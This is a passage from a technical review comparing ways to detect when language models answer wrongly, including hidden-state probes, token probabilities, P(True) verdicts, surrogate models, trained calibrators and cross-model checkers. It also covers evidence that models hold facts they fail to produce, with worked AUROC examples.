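A probe's lead usually shrinks when the test questions differ from those it was trained on. Gulati and Wunder trained each probe on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on the other. The untrained verdict score beat the probe in five of six cases. For Llama on MATH, the transferred probe scored 0.60, the verdict 0.70 and the surface features 0.77. The model's numerical precision and maximum reply length also differed between the two sets, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

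Liu and colleagues found smaller losses when moving between question-answering sets, but these were enough to reduce the white-box classifier's lead over the best untrained token score to 0.01 or less for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found the same pattern in code. They asked two models whether the models' own programs were correct, and compared the probability of "Yes" with a probe on the hidden state. When they trained and tested the probe on the same programming language, it beat the probability by 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 0.16 for gpt-oss-20b. When they tested it on a language it had not been trained on, the lead fell to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, a difference that was no longer statistically significant, and to almost zero for gpt-oss. The probability of "Yes" performed about equally well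 in every language.

They also searched the hidden state for six directions that control the verdict, meaning that copying the values along them from a run on one program into a run on another also carries over the verdict. On a new language, a probe limited to these directions predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right with an AUROC of 0.73, against 0.67 for an ordinary probe. Random sets of six directions did much worse. This is a promising way to make probes more robust, but it gave no reliable advantage for gpt-oss or for predicting whether the program itself was correct.

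Many of these AUROCs partly measure how well a method identifies hard problems, as with the classifier given only the subject. Campos and colleagues checked this by comparing only programs written for the same problem. On new languages, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 at predicting whether a program was correct, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled all the problems. The methods could help decide which problems need testing, but they were poor at choosing the best of several programs for the same problem.

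Untrained scores aren't fitted to a dataset, but their ranking also changes between tasks. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 estimators separately for each of three older open models on four tasks: short answers, long answers, faithfulness to a source text, and refusing questions about things that don't exist. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For a given model, the average tau between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13, so an estimator that beats another on one task has only about a 55% chance of beating it on a different task.

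Rankings were more consistent between models on the same task, with a tau of 0.66 to 0.71 for the short-answer and long-answer tasks and 0.30 to 0.34 for the other two. For an auditor choosing an untrained method, testing it on the right task therefore matters more than testing it on the right model, at least among models as similar as these three.

More access didn't guarantee a better score here either. Answer length predicted whether Llama 2 13B's answers were faithful to a source text with an AUROC of 0.75. The best estimator, which used attention weights and so required white-box access, had 0.69. Length worked mostly by separating short answers from long ones, and its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.57 among answers of similar length. Methods that measure how unusual a hidden state is were among the worst. Two of them were in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task,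 perhaps because a hallucinated answer is a typical output for the model that wrote it.

### The methods side by side

White-box access usually detects errors best when labeled answers from the same task are available, but it often beats a good alternative by 0.05 or less. Without such labels, a token probability or a yes-or-no verdict is often as good as a probe and much easier to get.

The table gives average AUROCs from four studies. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because they come from the same models, questions and grader. The averages cover four models on eight question-answering sets for Li and colleagues, three models on two sets for Liu and colleagues, three Llama 3 models on two sets with free-text answers for Sam and colleagues, and three models on two sets of mathematics problems for Gulati and Wunder. The hidden-state probe's average AUROC ranges from 0.69 to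 0.87 across columns, a wider spread than most gaps between methods within a column.

| Method | Access | Needs labels? | Extra cost per answer | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Sam and colleagues | Gulati and Wunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | No | A few tokens | 0.64 | 0.53 | – | – |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | No | Five samples | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| Semantic entropy | Text or log-probabilities | No | Several samples | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.58 | – |
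| Average token probability | Log-probabilities | No | None | 0.70 | 0.75 | – | – |
| P(True) or a similar verdict | Log-probabilities | No | One short request | 0.73 | – | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Classifier on token probabilities | Log-probabilities | Yes | Almost none | – | 0.78 | – | – |
| QueRE | Log-probabilities | Yes | About 50 short requests | – | – | 0.94 | – |
| Classifier on another model's hidden states | Text | Yes | One run of an open model | – | 0.83 | – | – |
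| Probe on the model's own hidden states | White-box | Yes | Almost none, or one short request | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

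## Do models know facts that their outputs do not show?

A probe can have a higher AUROC over many questions than every output-based score even if the model has no knowledge missing from its outputs, because the probe can do well just by recognizing subjects on which the model is weak. The model's activations can also indicate that an answer is probably wrong without containing the right one. A better test is whether the model can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

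### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a scoring method. Take a question *q*, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible incorrect ones, and let S(*q*, *a*) be the score of answer *a*. Then

K = share of pairs (*a*, *b*) for which S(*q*, *a*) > S(*q*, *b*),

where each pair has one correct answer *a* and one incorrect answer *b*. The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question. If K is 1, the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to that scoring method. K is almost the same as an AUROC computed on the answers to a single question.

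Here is an invented example with two correct answers and three incorrect ones.

| Answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | no | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Perth | no | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| The city of Canberra | yes | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The two correct and three incorrect answers form six pairs. Output probability ranks "Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth, and "The city of Canberra" above none of the incorrect answers, so K is 2/6 = 0.33. The probe ranks both correct answers above all three incorrect ones, so K is 1. If the probe had given "The city of Canberra" a score of 0.55, that answer would have ranked below Sydney, and K would have been 5/6 = 0.83.

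A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance. Nobody can try every external score, so an experiment can only show that knowledge is hidden from the ones it tested.

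### A thousand answers to each question

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions asking who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. A larger model from another family judged the answers. The researchers added the reference answer when the model hadn't produced it, which happened on 64% of the questions.

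The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state for the question and answer. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each with that correct answer and one incorrect answer sampled at a high temperature. Using only these questions was meant to train the probe to compare answers rather than to recognize questions the model can't answer. The external scores were the probability of the whole answer, that probability normalized for length, and P(True), which is the probability that the model calls a supplied answer correct.

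The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average lead over the best external score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a K of 0.70 is 40% higher than a K of 0.50.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Two of the candidate answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were incorrect. Of the eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the probe scored the correct one higher in all eight, P(True) in five, the answer's probability in three and the normalized probability in two. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples.

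On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect answer even though the model had never produced it. This share was still 7.2% when counting only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

This limits the gain from sampling more answers and choosing among them. When the probe picked from the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose from 21% to only 24%. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32%.

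### Did the probe learn what a plausible answer looks like?

The probe's training questions covered the same four relations as the test. Its correct examples were the model's top answers, and its incorrect ones came from sampling at temperature 2, which often produces strange text. The probe could therefore have learned that famous record labels tend to be correct answers and that odd names tend to be incorrect. It would then score a reference answer from a database above the model's made-up answers, whether or not the model had stored the fact.

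Some of the evidence counts against this. Gekhman and colleagues chose relations with many possible answers and kept the test questions out of the training set. The probe also wasn't just measuring how likely the model was to give an answer, because it ranked some answers first that had almost no chance of appearing. Luck doesn't explain much either, at least for marriages. The judge labeled about 315,000 answers to those questions, or roughly 220 per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the true spouse first. (Luck matters more when there are few candidates, as with the Volvo.)

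A direct check would be to score the same answers without the question, or after a different question of the same kind. If the true answer still scored highest, the probe would be responding to the answer alone. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran this kind of check on a task in which a model judges whether a conclusion follows from some premises. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.96 with the premises and 0.82 without them, so much of its signal came from the conclusion alone. When the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped, the AUROC was 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

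Even this check would miss some shortcuts. Married people often share a surname, and a book's title can suggest the author's nationality. A probe that learned such patterns would need to see the question to rank the answers, but its success wouldn't show that the model knows who married whom.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used another set of factual questions to study cases where a model had chosen the wrong first token for its answer. They tested whether a probe on the middle layers ranked the right token above up to eight tokens from other answers to the same type of question. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probe did so in 27% to 31% of the failures. A control probe trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, about what guessing among nine options would give, so the hidden states did contain some information about the right answer. However,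 two other ways of reading the hidden states often picked out different failures, and all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of them. This makes it risky to claim that a model has a particular fact.

Another check is to compare a model's hidden states with those of a second model, which should be about as good for judging general plausibility. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed. This advantage is small, but plausibility alone wouldn't produce it.

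*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) suggests that a probe's signal comes mostly from information passing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and from patterns in the answer itself when it doesn't. The 9% could be a mixture of both. Plausibility probably inflates the 40% gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Recognizing an answer and producing it

P(True) was the best external score in every combination, and Llama's gap is small because of it. For Llama, the probe's lead over the other two scores was considerably larger. The probability of an answer measures how readily the model would produce it, while P(True) and the probe both score a supplied answer. The probe therefore differs from the answer's probability in both access and task, and comparing it with P(True) instead removes most of the difference in task.

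Much of the knowledge that Llama rarely outputs is therefore available to anyone who can supply candidate answers and read the probability of the verdict. It is unknown why Gemma's verdicts fall so much further short. Gekhman and colleagues suggest differences in training or architecture but didn't test either explanation.

A probe that mostly detects whether the model would endorse an answer might reveal little about knowledge that the model's own verdicts miss. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on answers the model had confidently misjudged, both correct answers it rejected and wrong answers it endorsed. Lu subtracted the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then used the resulting direction to score answers from a different subject. In all eight tests, on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters,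 the endorsed wrong answers tended to score higher than the rejected correct ones (AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order).

This is good evidence that a direction trained on correctness can follow the model's own judgment rather than the truth when applied to a new subject. But Lu selected cases where the two conflict, so any signal that partly follows the model's judgment will do poorly on them. The probe in *Inside-Out* was tested on the same relations it was trained on, and it ranked answers better than P(True), so it must have used something besides the model's judgment.

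### Would better prompts or trained scores close the gap?

The comparison favored the probe because only the probe was trained on labeled answers. Gekhman and colleagues also used a single wording per question and didn't optimize their prompts for accuracy. A fairer test would compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same labels using many outputs, like the one Sam and colleagues built from about 50 follow-up questions. Until someone runs that test on these facts, the 40% is best read as the gap between a trained internal score and three untrained external ones.

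Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" to all 1,200 of their logic questions, although the correct answer to half of them was "NO". The model's logit for "YES" was always higher than its logit for "NO", but the difference between them still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Fitting a new cutoff for this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt did about as well.

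That result explains how a model's probabilities can reveal knowledge that its text doesn't show, but it doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and moving a cutoff doesn't change that order. The more relevant comparison is between the rankings produced by the probe and the logit difference. On the logic questions, the probe's AUROC was higher by 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. The same pattern may not hold for recalling facts, because the logic questions supply the premises. If it did, access to log-probabilities would reveal nearly everything a probe could. The probe's lead was also larger, at 0.118, on short problems about movement on a grid, which the smallest model could only partly solve.

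Prompting can bring out some facts. Ruscio and Thompson found questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, even though the wording of the question was the same. General encouragement helps much less. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a "think step-by-step" cue raised recall for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points on two sets of trivia questions. Reinforcement learning on such questions improved models' recall.

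### Evidence from larger models

*Inside-Out* covers models of only up to 9 billion parameters because of the compute required. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) covers models of up to 70 billion, including a reasoning model. A linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This extends the general finding to larger models, but the comparison is with written answers, which are a weaker baseline than P(True).

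Tests of commercial models have relied on behavior. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply the answer after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer all four questions about it, two in each direction. For example, two questions might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and the other two which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

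By these definitions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning. With reasoning, such models recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly. Questions in the reverse direction were harder when open-ended but generally no harder as multiple choice, which also suggests that models can recognize answers they fail to produce.

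The definitions widen the gap, since a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests but as known only if it passes all four. The passage may also help the model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. They suggest that facts that seem hidden may be ones the model recalls only in some contexts, so the right prompt could bring them out.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and the advantage often grew with more samples. For Qwen3-32B on one set of hard factual questions, reasoning nearly doubled that share in some cases. Most of the questions needed only a single fact, so breaking a problem into steps can't be the main explanation for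 the gain.

Part of the benefit came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 21% to 26% on one set of questions and from 46% to 55% on another. Recalling related facts also helped. A short list of facts from the reasoning, excluding statements that gave away the answer, recovered most of the gain even with reasoning off. When the recalled facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

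These two studies support the view that models store facts they often fail to produce, and extend it to much stronger models. They don't replicate the probe result, because neither compares hidden states with outputs. Gekhman is also an author of both, so they aren't fully independent of *Inside-Out*.

### What repeated failure shows

A model's failure to produce an answer, even over many attempts, doesn't show that it lacks the fact. A model that fails in 100 samples without reasoning may succeed when it reasons, and one that can't name a band may pick it from a list. Repeated samples from one prompt all share that prompt's weaknesses, so drawing more of them is a poor substitute for changing the test conditions. This argument doesn't require a probe to beat every possible output-based score.

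Even if an answer never appears in 1,000 samples from a single prompt, its chance of appearing on each draw could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If a million users sent that prompt, about 3,000 could see the answer. That matters if the developer meant to remove the fact, such as private information about a person. An auditor can report that the answer didn't appear in a given number of samples under given prompts and settings, but saying that the model doesn't know the fact is a much stronger claim.

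A model may have information that a probe fails to find. On longer versions of the grid problems, Villuri and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.58, and they concluded that there was nothing more for a linear probe to find. A nonlinear probe might still find something. A linear probe might too if the model reasoned first, because reasoning would change the model's hidden states.

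## Can another model predict when the target is wrong?

An auditor who can't read a closed model's hidden states can read an open model's instead, or ask an open model to check the closed model's answers. How well these methods work depends on whether the target (the model being audited) has information about its own correctness that other models lack. Liu and colleagues found that a classifier using another model's hidden states did as well on average as one using the target's own, which suggests that the target may have little such information. Later studies have tested this more directly.

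### Is a model the best judge of its own answers?

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether each of the two models would answer MMLU questions correctly. When the predictor was given the target's answer, Qwen did better than Llama on both targets, including Llama itself. Qwen is more accurate on MMLU (83.5% compared with Llama's 78.3%), so it was more likely to identify the right answer and detect that Llama's was different.

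Each model then had to predict success from the question alone, without seeing the answer. Qwen and Llama now did about equally well on both targets, with accuracies of 78.2% for Qwen and 77.6% for Llama in the highlighted comparison. If Llama had internal information about which questions it could answer, it should have predicted its own success better than Qwen did.

The result without answers is weaker than it looks because Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so a program that always predicted "right" for Llama would be about as accurate as either trained model. Accuracy could easily have missed a modest advantage in ranking the questions. AUROC would have been a better test because a constant guess scores no better than chance on it.

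### How much the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. They trained a classifier on the output of a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a vector. The encoder received only the question and, with 22.7 million parameters, is far too small to store many of the answers. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of a probe on Llama's hidden states, read before Llama answered.

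| Questions | Encoder | Probe | Encoder, fewer shortcuts | Probe, fewer shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (simple facts) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka (trivia) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Explain (long answers) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The encoder does well partly because Llama is better at some subjects than others. The format of a question also helps, since a guess is right half the time when there are two options. Even mistakes in the answer key can help. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a classifier can learn that answers to questions of this kind are often marked wrong. In the last two columns, the training and test questions covered different subjects, and the Mintaka set had no two-option questions.

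Seo and colleagues estimate what the model's own information contributes by subtracting the encoder's score from the probe's. The difference is only 0.06 on the original ParaRel questions. This estimate is rough, because a probe that detected real gaps in the model's knowledge would score only slightly higher than the encoder if those gaps were mostly in subjects the encoder had already flagged. Still, the question alone clearly explains much of a probe's apparent success. The probe scored 0.06 to 0.15 higher than the encoder in every column, but a larger model that read the same question might have matched it.

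### Testing where models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* makes that comparison with models of similar size. The targets were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its passages) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K, a set of school problems). The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question in the target, the other two models and an embedding model, which produces vectors rather than answers. They trained a separate probe on each model's states to predict whether the target would answer correctly.

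Across all questions, probes on the target's own states had no consistent advantage over the best probe on another model's states. Gemma's own states had a small lead on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting when the other two models were wrong. This suggests that Gemma's states represent questions better in general, rather than that they contain extra information about Gemma itself.

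However, the models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe could therefore predict whether the target was right by detecting whether the other model could answer correctly. Here is an invented example with 100 questions.

| | Other model right | Other model wrong |
|---|---|---|
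| **Target right** | 50 | 12 |
| **Target wrong** | 8 | 30 |

Suppose a probe on the other model's states detects perfectly whether that model will be right, and detects nothing else. There are 62 × 38 = 2,356 pairs of a question the target gets right and one it gets wrong. The probe orders 50 × 30 = 1,500 of them correctly and ties on 760, so its AUROC for the target's success is

(1,500 + 760/2) / 2,356 = 0.80.

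On the 20 questions where the models differ, the same probe is wrong every time and its AUROC is 0. A probe that detected the target's own success would have an AUROC of 1 on both sets. Testing on disagreements therefore shows whether a probe detects the target's success or a similar model's. The researchers still trained each probe on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse the other model's signal.

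On these disagreements, the target's own states did better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%, but they had no advantage in mathematics. The factual advantage was close to zero in early layers and usually appeared by layer 10 to 15, which fits the idea that the advantage comes from the model's attempt to recall the fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can detect.

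The 5% appears to be a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, so it is a smaller lead than it sounds. In a second analysis that added Qwen3-32B, the lead for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. Those figures imply that the probes on the target's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreements, averaged over layers. Qwen3-32B showed a similar lead on TriviaQA and HotpotQA and none on Mintaka. The models seem to have some private information about which facts they know, but it barely helped these probes predict the cases where models differ.

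As the example shows, testing on disagreements makes a probe on another model actively misleading, so a lead there overstates what an auditor would gain from the target's hidden states on an ordinary mix of questions. Grading errors would instead hide part of any real advantage, because they are concentrated among the disagreements. If a grader independently mislabeled 5% of each model's answers and the models appeared to disagree on 20% of questions, about two fifths of those disagreements would be grading errors. The study also doesn't test whether a model can recognize a particular wrong answer after writing it, because every probe used only the question.

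### Do a model's explanations reveal more?

A model's own explanations may contain information about it that other models can't supply. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by having other models predict a model's behavior. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Each of five predictor models then guesses what it will decide about a similar patient, whose description differs in one or two features. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the missing accuracy that the explanation restores:

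(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

Any sensible explanation could produce some of this gain, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They interpret this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. Part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own hidden reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also had an advantage.

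A simpler explanation is that a model's stated reasons reflect general beliefs that also affect its other decisions. A model that treats age as very important for heart disease will probably mention age when it explains any diagnosis, and the same belief will affect its next decision. Its explanations would then help predict its behavior even if it had no special access to how it reached a particular answer.

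These explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve. The study measures whether explanations help predict a model's next answer, not whether that answer is right, so it does little to help an auditor find factual errors.

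### Borrowing another model's probabilities

If the same questions are hard for different models, an open model's probabilities can serve as a surrogate for those of a closed one. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried this when GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 returned no probabilities. To score GPT-4's answer to a multiple-choice question, they used Llama 2 70B's confidence in its own answer. The table gives average AUROCs over 12 datasets.

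| Target | Target's stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Claude v1.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The combined score is a weighted average of GPT-4's stated confidence and Llama 2's probability. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half the questions, so its confidence alone couldn't separate them. Suppose it states 0.9 for two answers, while Llama 2's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55. With a weight of 0.4 on Llama 2, the combined scores are 0.92 and 0.76. Even a weight of 0.001, which does little more than break ties, gave most of the benefit.

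Llama 2 was much less accurate than GPT-4, but its confidence still helped identify hard questions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a surrogate worked better when it and the target tended to get the same questions right. The correlation between Llama 2's correctness and GPT-4's was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter version. However, the method measures only the difficulty of the question, and Llama 2 can have high confidence in a different answer from the one GPT-4 gave. The gains may also be smaller today, since newer models' stated confidence often ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably than GPT-4's did then.

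Chlenski and colleagues compared more recent surrogates with closed models. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's log-odds that another model's log-odds explain. The median r² between open and closed models was 0.67, but it was only 0.40 for the effects of deleting single sentences from the prompt. An open model can therefore predict a closed model's answers fairly well but poorly predict which parts of the input mattered.

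Even the 0.67 overstates how well a surrogate tracks the target's confidence, because much of it comes from the two models giving the same answers. Suppose two models have average log-odds of +3 when the right answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no", and both kinds of question are equally common. Within each group, their log-odds vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5. The models then have nothing in common in how sure they are within a group, but over all the questions

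r² = (9 / (9 + 1.5²))² = 0.64.

For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all the questions but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly, the median over all pairs fell to about 0.2. Agreement on the effects of deleting sentences was higher on these questions, at 0.51 to 0.56. A surrogate will often mislead an auditor who wants to know which of a closed model's correct answers were nearly wrong.

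Fidelity also varies with the task and the prompt. Across all pairs of models, the median r² for predictions was 0.72 on BoolQ but 0.22 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the other prompts it did so only 47% of the time. Selecting prompts where the surrogate was confident didn't improve this. An auditor therefore has to test a surrogate on the task it will be used for. Measuring fidelity this way requires log-probabilities from the target. With text-only access, the auditor can compare only answers and how often they recur.

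### Training a calibrator on past answers

A more direct approach is to train an open model on a record of which answers were right. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on roughly 10,000 graded MMLU answers from each of eight models. Given the question, the answering model's name and its full reply, Qwen3-8B learned to output "yes" or "no" for whether the reply was correct. The probability of "yes" is the confidence score. This calibrator needs only text from the target.

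The table compares it with P(True) from the target itself. The calibrator had seen no answers from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B during training.

| Target | Target's own P(True): AUROC / ECE | Calibrator: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.85 / 0.03 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.64 / 0.04 | 0.88 / 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.88 / 0.03 |

On both new models, the calibrator ranked answers at least as well as one trained on that model's own answers. An auditor could therefore train it on answers from open models and apply it to a closed model without any graded answers from the closed model, although someone would still have to check that it worked there.

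The calibrator seems to rely more on evaluating the answer than on what it learned about each model's weaknesses. In a version that was given only the chosen option instead of the whole reply, removing the model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The calibrator's accuracy fell when its input left out the wording of the reply, and fell further when it also left out the answer.

A calibrator's limited knowledge is a concern when auditing the strongest models. A calibrator with 8 billion parameters can recognize a wrong answer when it knows the right one, but on questions beyond its knowledge it has to rely on the subject and the wording. It outperformed the target's own P(True) by a wide margin for Llama 3 70B and Phi-3-mini, whose P(True) was poor, but by only 0.016 for Qwen3-32B. Only the calibrator was trained on graded answers in this comparison.

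Moving to new questions hurt calibration more than ranking. The calibrator trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.90 on TriviaQA, the same as one trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.11 instead of 0.02. Fitting a correction curve on 5% of the TriviaQA data, roughly 700 answers, reduced the ECE to 0.03.

### Checking the answer with a second model

An auditor without graded answers can measure how unlikely the target's answer is according to a second model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, feed the question and answer to an open checker model and read the probability it gives each answer token. Their score is the checker's perplexity on the answer, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the perplexity is 1.1. If the last token is a wrong date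 and the checker gives it a probability of 0.02, the perplexity rises to 4.1. The method takes little compute because the checker generates no text.

They compared this score with several alternatives, using open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs over pairs in which the checker was at least 5 percentage points more accurate than the target.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA without passages | GSM8K |
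|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker's perplexity on the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Checker's average token entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Checker's yes-or-no verdict | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the checker gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Target's semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The simplest signal, having the checker answer the question itself and comparing the two answers, gave the highest AUROC on three of the four sets and was far ahead on GSM8K. It takes more compute than reading a finished answer, especially when the checker has to reason, but it needs only one extra answer. The checker's verdict was close to chance, although Xiao and colleagues got good results from a similar verdict after training. Small models may need that training to judge answers reliably.

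Another weakness of perplexity is that unusual wording in a correct answer can raise it as much as a wrong fact can. The checker may also lack the same knowledge as the target. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Mistral 7B's answers on TriviaQA with passages, where the two were about equally accurate, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. Mistral's own token entropy had an AUROC of 0.85.

On MMLU, by contrast, a larger gap in accuracy between checker and target didn't improve the results, and the best pairs were models of the same size from different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that, on such questions, different training can matter more than greater ability. They didn't test a checker weaker than its target, as an auditor would be using when checking a leading closed model with an open one.

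### When the checker makes the same mistake

Checking by agreement depends on two quantities. Let *r* be the share of the target's right answers that the checker also gives, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that the checker also gives. Treating agreement as a yes-or-no score,

AUROC = (1 + *r* − *w*) / 2.

A weak checker lowers *r*, the share of the target's right answers that the checker also gives. Shared mistakes raise *w*, the same share for the target's wrong answers. If a checker gives 85% of the target's right answers and none of its wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.93. If it also gives half of the wrong ones, the AUROC falls to 0.68.

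Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. With three wrong options, random choices among them would match a third of the time. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, puts the figure on one leaderboard at about 60%. The rate was higher for models that had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, so using a stronger checker may raise *w* as well as *r*.

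Asking many models doesn't necessarily show when the target is wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select the right answer.

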